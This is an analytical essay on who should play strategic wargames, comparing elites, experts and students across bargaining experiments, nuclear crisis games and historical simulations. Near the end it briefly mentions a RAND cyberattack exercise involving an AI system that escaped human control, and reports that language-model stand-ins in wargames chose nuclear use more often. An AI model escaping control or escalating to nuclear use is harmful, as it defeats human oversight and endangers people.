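In the version that LeVeck and colleagues used, the responder states in advance the lowest offer she would accept. If her minimum is $25, the average among students, and the proposer offers $28, she gets $28 and the proposer keeps $72. If her minimum is $31, the average among elites, the same offer fails and both players get nothing. The difference in minimums changes the outcome only for offers between $25 and $31, so its effect depends on how often proposers make offers in that range.

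LeVeck and colleagues compared 102 elites with 132 students. Sixty-seven of the elites came from government, 27 from companies and 8 from think tanks and advocacy organisations. The elites demanded more than the students did and also offered more as proposers, averaging $43 compared with $39. Both differences were statistically significant.

This means that elites were tougher than students in one role and more generous in the other, and the two differences nearly cancel out. The published standard errors imply how widely individual offers and demands varied. If both roughly follow a bell curve, we can estimate how often a randomly chosen demand would exceed a randomly chosen offer:

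| Proposer | Responder | Estimated share of bargains that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 28% |
| Elite | Elite | 30% |
| Student | Elite | 37% |
| Elite | Student | 21% |

These estimates are rough, since real offers tend to cluster at round numbers such as $50. They suggest that a game played entirely by students would roughly match the rate of agreement among elites, even though both the offers and the demands would be wrong. A game between students and former officials could be much less accurate, even though it would seem more realistic.

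LeVeck and colleagues did not test mixed pairs, and people might change their offers if they knew whom they were facing. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor describe an experiment by Hedinger and Goette in which Swiss airline pilots and university students could pass money to a partner, who then decided how much to return. The money grew in value each time it changed hands, so both players gained if they trusted each other. Pilots passed more than students did when they knew their partner was another pilot, but trust was lower when pilots and students played together. A player's willingness to cooperate therefore depends partly on who the other players are. An organiser who seats one former ambassador among a dozen students may not see how the ambassador would treat another ambassador.

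The elites' higher demands are surprising because elites were more patient and thought further ahead than the other group. Within both groups, people with more of either trait demanded less, presumably because they saw that a high demand risked losing the money. The best predictor LeVeck and colleagues found was experience. Elites with more years in their field made higher offers and higher demands.

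LeVeck told UC Merced's news service that people in high-level negotiations learn over their careers that they do better by making fair offers and rejecting low ones. This is plausible, but the study compared people at different stages of their careers and did not follow anyone over time, so the same pattern would appear if negotiators who accepted poor deals tended to leave the profession. LeVeck's explanation also seems to conflict with the claim by Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor that experience generally brings people closer to the rational, self-interested decision-maker of economic theory. The two claims are consistent if refusing a bad offer costs money once but builds a reputation that helps in later negotiations. Officials might then carry a sensible habit from work into an anonymous game where it no longer helps them.

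Age is another possible explanation. The elites were 51 on average, and those with the most experience were also the oldest. To separate age from experience, LeVeck and colleagues looked at 1,007 people recruited through an online labour market, who varied widely in age but typically had no background in economic policy or business strategy. Older people in that sample did not make noticeably higher demands. This is decent evidence against the age explanation, although ageing may affect online workers differently from people who run government departments.

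The stakes may also have affected the results. The researchers picked one game at random and paid only the two people in it. A senior executive who rejected a low offer out of annoyance gave up only a small chance of winning perhaps $20, far less than a leader could lose by turning down a treaty.

David Victor draws a bolder conclusion in UC San Diego's *Seasoned Policymakers Drive the Fairest Bargain of All*. He suggests that concerns about fairness help to explain gridlock in climate negotiations, and that the world's problems might be easier to solve than many experts think. The experiment can't support that much, because climate negotiators usually have instructions from their governments and must win support for the result at home, and countries that agree on the need for fairness often disagree about what is fair. But the experiment does give game designers a reason to doubt results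 in which a student team accepts a very lopsided deal, since experienced officials seem more likely to refuse one.

### Who counts as an elite

The people in these samples held very different jobs. According to their appendix, LeVeck and colleagues approached members of Congress, their chiefs of staff and legislative directors, leaders of federal agencies, company vice presidents and people at advocacy organisations. The 2014 treaty sample also included civil servants from state governments. Recruiting this broadly is a reasonable way to find enough participants, but it makes a finding such as "elites demanded $31" hard to apply to a particular role in a game. The average for chiefs of staff could be quite different from the average for former cabinet members, and samples of about a hundred are too small to show such a difference.

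Defining elites by their position also fits poorly with the theory that experience makes them decide differently. Such a definition counts a newly elected member of Congress as an elite on her first day, but may exclude someone who has spent thirty years negotiating for more famous people.

Even people who have held the same post can disagree about basic strategy. Carla Hills and Susan Schwab both served as US Trade Representative under Republican presidents. In the mid-2000s, Hills thought that a round of world trade talks was failing partly because the American public didn't know what was at stake. Schwab blamed the difficulty of negotiating with more than 150 countries on so many issues. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues use this example to argue that individual traits matter. Such differences are also a problem for a game in which one former official plays a role, as they were when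 Rogers stood in for Reagan.

One laboratory ran both San Diego experiments, with similar recruitment methods and much the same researchers, so the results do not independently confirm each other. If the officials among its contacts happen to be unusually cooperative or fair-minded, both studies will be biased in the same way.

### Legislators and ordinary biases

A comparison of elected politicians with ordinary citizens gives less support to the idea that experience makes people more rational. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the same decision tasks to both groups, using sitting legislators from Belgium, Canada and Israel. The tasks tested for familiar errors, such as continuing with a failing project because one has already spent money on it, or preferring a policy merely because it is already in place. The politicians were as prone to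 these errors as the citizens, and in some cases more so.

Several of these results matter because they concern treatment effects, for which ordinary participants are supposed to be safer stand-ins. For example, describing an option as the existing policy influenced legislators more than it influenced citizens.

The result also goes against the prediction that experienced people are less attached to what they already have, possibly because politicians have to defend their past decisions in public. A legislator who abandons a project admits that the money was wasted. If so, the habit comes from the job, but it makes decisions worse. A student who inherits a failing military campaign at the start of a game has no record to defend and may withdraw much more readily than a real leader would.

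### Executives, trust and practice

Fewer experiments have used senior executives. In one study that Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor describe, the guessing game was played by undergraduates, doctoral students in economics, university trustees, and a group of 20 chief executives, company presidents and board chairmen. Players with skill and training in game theory came closer to the theoretical solution than the others, by about one step of reasoning. For this narrow task, training in game theory seems to have helped more than experience running a company.

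Executives appear to differ from students in how much they trust others but to respond to incentives in much the same way. In *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, Fehr and List (2004) ran an experiment with chief executives from Costa Rica's coffee industry and students. One player could send money to another, the researchers multiplied it, and the recipient chose how much to return. In one version, the sender could also threaten a fine if the recipient returned too little.

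The chief executives sent more money than the students and returned more, so they ended up better off. In both groups, recipients returned less when the sender threatened a fine. Recipients returned the most when the sender could have threatened a fine but chose not to. A study of students alone would have correctly shown that threats can damage trust, but it would have underestimated how much the executives trusted each other to begin with.

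This pattern would support the use of student samples. Guillaume Fréchette's review of economics experiments, *Laboratory Experiments: Professionals versus Students*, similarly found that most of the studies he examined would have led researchers to the same broad conclusions about economic theory with either group. But an organiser can't use that finding to estimate how often two companies would honour an agreement, because students and professionals could support the same conclusion and still honour agreements at different rates.

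Professionals may also differ from students in how quickly they work out what to do. Cooper, Kagel, Lo and Gu (1999) compared Chinese managers and students in a game modelled on central planning, in which some players ran firms and others were planners who set the firms' targets. If a productive firm produced a lot, the planner could tell it was productive and give it a tougher target, so the strategic choice was to hold back output. According to Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor, experienced managers played more strategically than students, and their advantage was largest in decisions that resembled their real work.

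Despite the managers' advantage, students may also be able to learn the strategy with practice. Many players in both groups needed repeated rounds to discover that holding back would benefit them. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor report that, in other games with several rounds, only about a fifth of players choose the best strategy the first time they play, but about two-thirds find it after playing repeatedly.

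Differences in learning speed are easy to mistake for lasting differences in judgement. Suppose managers need two rounds to discover a strategy and students need six. An experiment that stops after three rounds will show a large gap between the groups, and one that runs for ten will end with almost none. Most strategic simulations are closer to the three-round experiment, since each team plays the scenario once. A student who gives away too much in her first negotiation may only lack practice, and a few more rounds could bring her closer to how an experienced negotiator would play.

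Practice teaches players the rules and how their opponents are likely to respond, but in a student game those opponents are other students. If they accept low offers, a student who practises against them will learn to make low offers, and so become a worse guide to how officials bargain with each other.

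## Whether expertise and seniority change play in wargames

Apart from some bargaining games, the experiments so far tested people who decided alone. Presidents and ministers usually argue with their advisers before deciding, and most wargames imitate this by putting players in teams. Teamwork could make expertise matter more if novices defer to the one expert, or less if they outvote her.

### Experts on mixed teams

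Schneider and colleagues ran a nuclear crisis game with 115 teams, one of the few games large enough to look for differences by expertise and seniority. In the game, two neighbouring states with equal nuclear forces dispute a border region. In the first scenario, the rival stirs up a revolt there, sends in security forces and declares the region its own. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams of four to six people divided the cabinet posts among themselves, discussed the crisis and chose from a list of sixteen actions. No opponent responded, and the second scenario opened the same way whatever a team had done in the first, so Schneider and colleagues could compare teams directly.

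The researchers ran the game wherever they could find players. At MIT and Tufts, these were graduate students in international relations and business. In Norway and Argentina, they were mostly naval officers attending an alumni event. Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, supplied technical specialists and early-career policy staff, and players of the online version ranged from students to a former head of state. More than half of the 580 players called themselves senior professionals, meaning they had at least fifteen years of experience, though not necessarily in government. As a group, the players were much more experienced than a seminar class, but very few can have held the post they played.

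Most teams refrained from using nuclear weapons. In the first scenario no team used them, and 38 of 115 put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second, 79 of the 97 teams that played it raised the alert, and 9 used nuclear weapons. All nine were teams that Schneider and colleagues had told they could hack the rival's nuclear command system.

In an online supplement, Schneider and colleagues also break the results down by who was on the team. The table gives the main comparisons, some of them calculated by subtracting one published figure from another or adding figures across sites. The categories overlap, so a team can appear in several rows.

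| Team | Raised alert, first scenario | Raised alert, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one nuclear expert | 23 of 60 | 39 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| No nuclear expert | 15 of 55 | 40 of 49 | 3 of 49 |
| All male | 15 of 32 | 25 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mostly female | 3 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Average age 20 to 29 | 2 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Average age 50 or over | 11 of 23 | 13 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
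| Norway and Argentina (mostly officers) | 9 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| MIT and Tufts (graduate students) | 6 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

Teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons about twice as often as teams without one, but the difference is only three teams, far too few to draw a conclusion from. Both kinds of team raised the alert equally often in the second scenario. Cyber experts made even less difference. Teams with one raised the alert slightly less often in both scenarios and used nuclear weapons in 5 of 48 cases, compared with 4 of 49 for teams without one.

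Expertise may still matter. About 16 percent of the players described themselves as nuclear experts, or roughly 93 people spread over 60 teams, so the typical "expert" team had one or two experts and three or four other people.

An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose that a team of five decides by majority vote, and that each of the four non-experts favours raising the alert with probability one third. The expert's vote decides the matter only when the other four split evenly:

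probability that the expert's vote decides = 6 × (1/3)² × (2/3)² ≈ 0.30

If experts are 20 percentage points more likely than other people to favor raising the alert, having one on the team increases the team's rate of raising it by only 0.30 × 20, or 6 points. Detecting a difference that small would take about 800 teams with an expert and 800 without. Real teams don't simply vote, and a persuasive expert may win over the others, but teams can also override a determined player. In the survey after the game, one player acting as head of state reported having been "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

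In the first scenario, the alert rate was 47 percent among all-male teams and 21 percent among mostly female teams. If the sex of the players made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. Two more alerts among the mostly female teams would have raised their rate to 36 percent.

Adding teams would not solve another problem, which is that Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned players to teams within each site but did not randomly assign people to sites. A gathering of naval officers will probably produce more all-male teams than a graduate school does, so a difference between men and women could be a difference between officers and students. The officers' teams did raise the alert more often in the first scenario, by 24 percentage points. Experimental conditions explain little of that gap, since the larger share of officers' teams that could hack the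 rival would account for only about 3 points. Chance is a more serious alternative explanation, because a gap this large would arise by luck nearly one time in five. Even the two graduate schools differed widely, with six of the 14 MIT teams raising the alert and none of the seven Tufts teams doing so.

Age gives the best hint that seniority matters. In the first scenario, the share of teams that raised the alert rose with their average age, from 15 percent for teams in their twenties to 30, 33 and then 48 percent for teams of 50 or over. If age made no difference, a trend this strong would appear by chance about 5 percent of the time, which is right at the conventional threshold for significance. The evidence is weaker because this is one of several breakdowns in the same supplement, and the pattern mostly disappears in the second scenario. It is also hard to interpret, because raising an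 alert can be a threat or the routine precaution of someone who has spent a career worrying about surprise attack.

Schneider's impression from years of running games, she later told Jonathan Movroydis in an interview for the Hoover Institution, is that expertise matters more in technical or tactical games than in games about grand strategy, where undergraduates play much as senior practitioners do. She also said that Americans of every background tend to open by gathering intelligence and playing for time, while some of her foreign players are more aggressive from the start. In The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most interesting scholarly puzzles'*, she gives an example of how technical expertise changes play: cyber experts sometimes activate the reserves or the National Guard to help defend networks at home, which wouldn't occur to most other players.

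Schneider's impressions fit the supplement reasonably well, and she has watched far more of these games than most people. But her point about grand strategy concerns a team's overall approach, and two groups that both open cautiously can still differ by 20 percentage points in how often they raise the alert.

She also told Movroydis that officers in South America were more willing than NATO officers to attack an opponent's nuclear forces early, perhaps because they had not spent fifty years hearing about nuclear stability. If she is right, "military experience" is too broad a category for choosing players. An Argentine captain and a Norwegian captain with similar careers may have learned different ideas about which targets are too dangerous to hit.

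### National security experts in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a later game with a more specialised pool of players. The 214 participants had backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academia, and played in 48 teams. They took the roles of deputy cabinet officials and commanders advising the President. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are crowding a US carrier group near Taiwan, and the teams must recommend rules for opening fire, including whether to let a new automated defence system choose its own targets. In the second move, the system has misfired and killed Chinese fishermen, and the teams plan a response.

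The experimenters varied the system's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither detectably changed the teams' choices. China's actions after the deaths did affect those choices. Some teams learned that China was moving to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan, and others that it was calling for calm.

The players filled in a survey about their expertise, age, sex and education, but Lamparth and colleagues do not report whether any of this predicted what the human teams chose. They tested the effect of background only on players simulated by language models, which is not evidence about people. So despite the expert sample, we can't tell from the experiment whether a team of former intelligence officers would decide differently from a team of professors, or whether either would differ from students.

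The study by Lamparth and colleagues offers one indirect clue about whether the choice of players affects play. Teams that had taken aggressive actions in the first move took aggressive actions in the second 94 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for teams that had taken de-escalatory ones. The absolute figures mean little, because the study counted quite mild options as aggressive, including a military posture meant to preserve the status quo. But the gap suggests that something about a team persists from one decision to the next. It might be the players' outlook, which matters for choosing a player pool, or it might be that a team chooses a course of action in its first discussion and then sticks to it.

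Schneider, who worked on this game too, told Movroydis that her group is now examining whether soldiers, technologists and students play it differently, using a sample that has grown to about 300 people. That would be a more direct test than anything published from the series so far, though few of the players will have sat on the committee they are simulating.

### Officials who held back and a public that approved

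People who have held senior posts seem far more restrained than the public. In the 26 Cold War games that Pauly studied, held between 1958 and 1972, senior officials were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked members of the American public about an imaginary war with Iran. According to Stanford News (2017), 60 percent would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers.

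The number of civilian deaths hardly affected support for the strike. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that support was just over 59 percent whether the strike would kill 100,000 people or 2 million. War on the Rocks reports that more than 40 percent would have killed 100,000 Iranians even when a settlement that left Iran's supreme leader in a spiritual role could have ended the war.

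Officials seem to be far more cautious than the people they govern, so a game played by members of the public would probably contain far too many nuclear strikes. Ludvik (2019), assessing Pauly's study in *Article Review 120*, notes that the senior players were much more cautious than undergraduates in similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. Because both groups played in roughly the same period and format, this is better evidence about the players themselves than the contrast with a survey half a century later. But Ludvik gives no figures, and the "similar" games may still have differed in ways that made a nuclear strike more tempting.

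Demographics don't offer an easy explanation. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) use Sagan and Valentino's results to argue that young people and graduates should be less hawkish than others. Senior officials are nearly all graduates, which should make them less willing than the public to strike, but they are also older, which should make them more willing. Professional experience doesn't always favour restraint either. In Mintz and colleagues' counterterrorism experiment, officers were much readier to act than students.

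The officials in the games and the respondents in the survey also faced different situations. Ludvik reports that players raised fear of retaliation as a reason against nuclear use in 12 of the 26 games, the belief that nuclear weapons served no military purpose in 9, concern for reputation in 8, and ethical objections in only 3. Fear of retaliation barely applied in the survey, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. Sagan and Valentino also presented the strike as a way to end the war, an assurance the officials did not have. Players in a 1972 game called EPSILON complained that nobody could assure them that a nuclear strike would not escalate the conflict, or that it would achieve a worthwhile political objective.

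An official might therefore show much less restraint when answering Sagan and Valentino's question than when playing a game. Members of the public might also soon become more restrained if they had to plan a war against the Soviet Union.

Some of the games may not have tempted players to use nuclear weapons. Ludvik points out that Pauly's appendix describes one scenario only as a "Poland crisis". If this meant Soviet troops suppressing an uprising while NATO watched, as happened in Hungary in 1956, nobody would expect an American nuclear strike, and we would learn little about officials from its absence. He also considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons debatable. But at least one scenario can't be dismissed for lack of temptation. The designers of a game called DETEX tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, and the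 players still couldn't see how using them would deter further attacks.

The article *Politically unthinkable* examines why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but have not been used in practice since 1945. It argues that designers should include the political obstacles to using them. On this view, a scenario that leaves out those obstacles may produce too many nuclear strikes, no matter who is playing.

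The format of the question also matters. Approving of a president's decision is easier than making it, and people who answer alone don't have to defend their answer to a colleague. Researchers who repeated part of the Iran survey write in Iran Daily that support dropped dramatically after slight changes to the question, especially if they first got people to think about the ethics or legality of targeting civilians. They give no figures there, so it's hard to know how much weight this deserves. Newer experiments also find that such answers shift easily. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) tested nearly 3,000 Americans and found that support for a nuclear strike depends on the options people compare it with, and that even opponents of nuclear weapons become more accepting as the projected number of American deaths rises.

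Carelessness in surveys probably contributes, though it can't explain the whole gap. When Schneider and colleagues put the same scenario to online players and to survey respondents, 97.5 percent of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73 percent of the respondents. Suppose that everyone else in such a survey answers at random, and that only 10 percent of attentive people support a strike. The survey would then report:

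0.73 × 10% + 0.27 × 50% ≈ 21%

That is double the true figure but nowhere near 60 percent.

Face-to-face play may itself also discourage violence. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021), a history of games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, treats physical play as essential to players' ethical judgements there and contrasts it with the computer-based games that followed. Lamparth and colleagues cite the same history for the finding that replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use. The RAND players also differed from people today because many had fled or lived through the Second World War, so the caution of officials in 1964 may not show how officials would play now.

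Of these explanations, the scenario and the format seem to me the strongest, because they account for the specific reasons that officials gave.

The Stanford undergraduates suggest that who plays makes some difference. But people who have never held high office can also hesitate to use nuclear weapons. The 580 players in Schneider's game were mostly neither officials nor undergraduates, and they used nuclear weapons in only 9 percent of second-scenario games, even with an invasion under way.

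### Large numbers without leaders

Unlike the Cold War games, the online game SIGNAL was played hundreds of times, and it is very unlikely that any of the players were senior officials. Reddie and Goldblum recruited players through personal networks, a Berkeley laboratory and Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and analysed 425 games with three players each.

Each player runs an invented country, known only by its colour, on a map of hexagons. Over five rounds, players compete for the highest score by building towns and bases, gathering resources and keeping their territory. Two of the three countries have nuclear weapons. In about half the games, chosen at random, those two also had "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as a precise low-yield warhead that destroys one hexagon instead of six. Reddie and Goldblum wanted to know whether having tailored weapons makes nuclear use more likely.

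Jenny Oberholtzer and colleagues were among those who questioned, in *Science* in 2019, using non-elite players to study national security. In reply, Reddie and Goldblum cite Kertzer's finding that elites and the public mostly respond alike, as well as their own data. Games that included more players with a degree, knowledge of nuclear issues or work experience in national security showed "only negligible differences" in nuclear use.

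This reply is weaker than it sounds because none of those markers identifies a senior policymaker, which is what the critics mean by an elite. The estimates are also imprecise. Each additional player with a national security background raised the odds of nuclear use in a game by about 8 percent, but the 95 percent range runs from a fall of about 20 percent to a rise of about 46 percent. An effect at either end would matter a good deal when choosing players.

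The results for individual players also can't show which kind of player is more inclined to use nuclear weapons. Reddie and Goldblum's estimates for whether a player used them are identical to those for whether anyone in the game did. That would happen if every nuclear strike drew a nuclear reply, or if the analysis counted both nuclear players whenever one of them fired. In either case, both nuclear players in a game would have the same recorded outcome.

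Their figures on who fired first are more informative. Women had about 28 percent lower odds of first use than men. Players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues had about 26 percent lower odds than those who didn't, though this difference isn't significant by the usual standard. Yet players made more use of the largest warheads in games with more national security professionals. With this many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, and together the results don't support a general claim that experts are either cautious or aggressive.

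The rules seem to have mattered far more than the players' backgrounds. The published estimates imply that someone used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of SIGNAL games. They also imply a rate of about 61 percent in the games with only the larger warheads, even when Reddie and Goldblum excluded the final round, after which nobody can retaliate. The rate in Schneider's second scenario was 9 percent. SIGNAL players compete for points on behalf of a coloured country, with no colleagues to persuade and no population that feels real. Using the 73 percent figure to forecast how often nuclear powers go to war would be a misuse of the game, even if the players were generals.

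Even the treatment effect changed with the format. Reddie and Goldblum also ran a survey experiment with 208 people, based on similar situations:

| | Larger warheads only | With tailored weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| SIGNAL games with nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| Survey respondents who recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Survey respondents who ranked it as their top option | 9% | 15% |

Tailored weapons seem to have made no difference in the game but a very large difference in the survey. Part of the survey effect may be mechanical, since respondents could recommend as many options as they liked and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to choose from. The difference in respondents' top choices is much smaller and not statistically significant. The effect did not carry over from the survey to the game, even though treatment effects are supposed to be safer to generalise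 than levels. Neither the survey nor the game used elites.

Oberholtzer and colleagues have a point about applying SIGNAL to policy, but recruiting officials would not remove the main difficulty. A few dozen officials would have been too few to measure the effect of tailored weapons with any precision, and they would still have been playing the same game for points.

### The officials who played SIGMA

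The SIGMA games on Vietnam, which ran from 1962 to 1967, come closest to the ideal of having the real decision-makers play. In an interview with Movroydis, Schneider lists among the players in the two 1964 games McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser; John McCone, the director of the CIA; Maxwell Taylor and Earle Wheeler, successive chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Curtis LeMay, who commanded the Air Force.

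The format also resembled government more closely than most games do. A working group of generals, colonels and senior civilians met every day for two weeks and sent recommendations to the principals, who met less often. A control team of regional and military experts decided the results of each move, including how well the bombing worked and how the public reacted.

The American side escalated step by step, answering each enemy move with a slightly stronger one. The control team judged that this "nibbling" did little to weaken the Viet Cong, and the games pointed to a long, expensive war that would be unpopular at home. Johnson's advisers then recommended much the same policies for the real war, with similar results.

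The officials' choices in the game were a good guide to what they would later recommend, as one would hope from real decision-makers. The control team supplied the forecast that those choices would fail. People often describe the game as having predicted the future, but the source of each prediction matters when deciding who should play. Well-briefed students might have chosen differently, perhaps by giving up on gradual escalation sooner, and so been a worse guide to the Johnson administration.

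But playing the game did not change the officials' policy. A sponsor who saw the bombing fail in the game and predicted that they would now try something else would have been wrong. Schneider calls their behaviour a puzzle. They may have thought the control team too pessimistic, or they may have faced pressures in office that the game left out, such as the political damage from appearing to abandon an ally. The President was also missing from Schneider's list of players. Even a game with most of his senior advisers could show only what Johnson would hear from them, not what he would decide.

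Games like this would be hard to study today even if officials agreed to play, because the records may contain almost no evidence of how players reached their decisions. In the 1960s, stenographers took down what the players said, which is why Pauly could examine their reasons decades later. Schneider says modern reports usually summarise the discussion for a sponsor and leave out remarks that might embarrass someone.

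## Whether an assigned role overrides the player's own outlook

The SIGMA officials may have acted as they did because their jobs left them little room to do anything else. They wanted to stop South Vietnam from falling without provoking a much larger war, and slowly raising the pressure seemed like a way to do both. If so, graduate students with the same objective, enemy and reports would probably have escalated step by step too.

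On this view, it matters little who plays a role, because the role comes with an objective, a rival and a stream of information. A pacifist who plays an admiral still learns that enemy ships are approaching, and she has a fleet to send but no aid budget. Her teammates expect her to speak for the navy, and her rival will take the strait if she does nothing.

Two games about advanced AI fit this view. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three of the researchers facilitated. The companies generally ended up racing, and often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally, even though many of the players worked on AI or its governance,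 or were training to. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players act as senior US officials during a massive cyberattack. The players favoured very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system that had escaped human control.

The age gap in Schneider's nuclear crisis game mostly disappeared in the scenario where the rival invades. Perhaps a threatening enough situation pushes everyone the same way, but most teams raised the alert in that scenario, which left little room for an age difference.

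The AI games are weaker evidence than they look. The RAND players' responses show that information mattered, but not that a general and a student would have reacted to it alike. In Intelligence Rising, teams may race because the rules set victory conditions for each of them. If so, we should expect almost any players to race, but real companies would do the same only if they had the same goals as the teams.

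### What the view predicts

If roles dominate, different player pools should make similar choices when they play the same role. A good test would measure people's outlook first and then assign roles at random, leaving some people to answer for themselves. Random assignment matters because hawks might otherwise volunteer to play admirals. In this invented example, the figures are the share of each group that favours a strike:

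| | Answering for themselves | Playing the President | Playing the rival admiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doves | 20% | 45% | 75% |
| Hawks | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Gap | 40 points | 5 points | 5 points |

Taking on either role removes seven-eighths of the gap between hawks and doves. The first column is essential because a large difference between the roles would not by itself show that outlook had stopped mattering. Suppose that 30 percent of doves and 70 percent of hawks favoured a strike as President, while 60 percent of doves and 100 percent of hawks did as the admiral. The roles would differ by 30 points, but taking on either one would not have narrowed the gap between hawks and doves.

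Even the results in the table would not show that the players behaved like real presidents. For example, if the briefing left out that the President faces an election in three weeks, hawks and doves could agree on a choice that the real President would not make.

*Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, a survey experiment with nearly 5,000 US citizens, used part of this design. The researchers randomly told some respondents to take the perspective of the leader of China or India, then asked all respondents for their own views on whether the United States should accept treaty limits on carbon emissions or nuclear weapons. They expected the prompt to increase support for cooperation more among Republicans and independents than among Democrats, who already tend to favour it. The experiment can test whether people's politics change how they respond to a foreign leader's perspective, but not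 whether a role overrides their politics, because everyone answered as an American and nobody had to decide anything for China or India.

### Students matched to the leaders of 1914

Charles and Margaret Hermann chose players for their personality, which would be pointless if roles dominated. *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) reported two runs of a simulation at Northwestern University in the summer of 1961, in which students played leaders of five of the powers that went to war in 1914.

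They first picked people who had shaped each government's decisions, whatever their formal rank, and who had left enough material to study. They chose Philippe Berthelot, a French official with no authority to bind his government, because he was running the foreign ministry while the president and premier were in Russia, and the acting foreign minister relied on him heavily. For Austria-Hungary, they chose the army chief Conrad over Emperor Franz Joseph, who was old, recovering from a serious illness and less influential.

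Hermann and Hermann coded each leader's traits from documents, using categories from standard personality questionnaires, and used personality tests to match students to the leaders. They also disguised the diplomatic messages of 1914 and removed the geography, because a student who recognised the crisis might re-enact what he remembered from history lessons.

How well students matched the leaders depended on how accurately the leaders' traits were coded. Nobody checked whether a second coder would have found the same traits, and the sample of material for each leader was very small. Hermann and Hermann call the traits "tentative approximations". A student matched to Conrad therefore resembled one interpretation of limited evidence about him.

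Some players may also have realised that the simulation was based on the outbreak of the First World War. Near the end of one run, a messenger seems to have pointed out the parallel to several players. When a questionnaire afterwards asked which past events the simulation resembled, most players ticked more than one. Hermann and Hermann admit that it isn't clear how much more the game resembled 1914 than, say, Hitler's ultimatum to Poland.

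The hostility in the students' messages was coded much more reliably, and the simulation was compared with documents from 1914. But comparisons across only five countries are fragile. For example, one pattern in the historical data was statistically significant for the five powers in the simulation, but not in a similar test that also included Serbia.

Two runs are too few to show how often such players would go to war. The 95 percent range for the underlying rate would be about 16 to 100 percent if both runs ended in war, and about 1 to 99 percent if only one did. July 1914 happened only once, so we don't know how likely war was then either.

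To find out whether personality mattered, researchers would need to repeat the simulation with students deliberately mismatched to the leaders. More runs with matched students alone would not show whether they went to war because they resembled the leaders or because the same alliances and ultimatums would have pushed anybody into war. If matched groups went to war 70 percent of the time and mismatched groups 40 percent, researchers would need about 42 runs of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Hermann and Hermann claimed only that their runs illustrated what a larger research programme might do.

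### Real officials in the same job

Governments offer a different kind of test because people with varying outlooks hold the same offices. If the office determined the decision, it should matter little whether a president's advisers were hawks or doves. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) studied 2,685 deliberations between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, using machine learning to estimate how hawkish each official was. Presidents became more likely to choose conflict as hawks came to dominate the debate, even after controlling for the presidents' own dispositions.

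A president who is already leaning towards force in a particular crisis may choose to consult more hawks, so the study doesn't prove that the advisers caused all of the difference. Still, its findings are hard to reconcile with the view that anyone in the advisers' jobs would have given the same advice.

Officials also draw different conclusions from the same information. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with decision-makers from the Israeli parliament about costly signals, such as an expensive troop movement or a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. Both kinds of signal made a country seem more determined, but how credible the decision-makers found them varied a good deal with their foreign policy dispositions, not with their military or political experience.

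This is a problem for the view that roles dominate, which assumes that players with the same reports will see the same situation. It also complicates the case for recruiting experienced players, because a hawkish student may come closer than a dovish general to reading a troop movement as a hawkish general would.

Giving players a realistic team structure doesn't seem to remove the biases they bring with them. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large group experiments on biases such as taking risks to avoid a loss. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals.

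### Playing another party or country

Even a player with clear objectives has to imagine how the person in the role thinks. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that even US citizens were bad at switching quickly between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. The players, who were mostly Western, were also more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones.

Kertzer, Brooks and Brooks (2021), in *Do Partisan Types Stop at the Water's Edge?*, found that Americans' stereotypes of what each party's supporters want in foreign policy match those supporters' actual preferences rather well. Players who have trouble portraying American presidents may therefore know what the other party wants but find it hard to argue for it after spending the first half of the game defending the opposite.

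Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in Intelligence Rising, elections that shift power to the right can set back US policy on AI, and China is generally more consistent and rational in its efforts to reduce risk. Both may be true of the real world. But 34 of the 35 games with a fixed location took place in Europe or the United States, so the pattern could instead reflect how the game's players imagine Republicans and Chinese officials.

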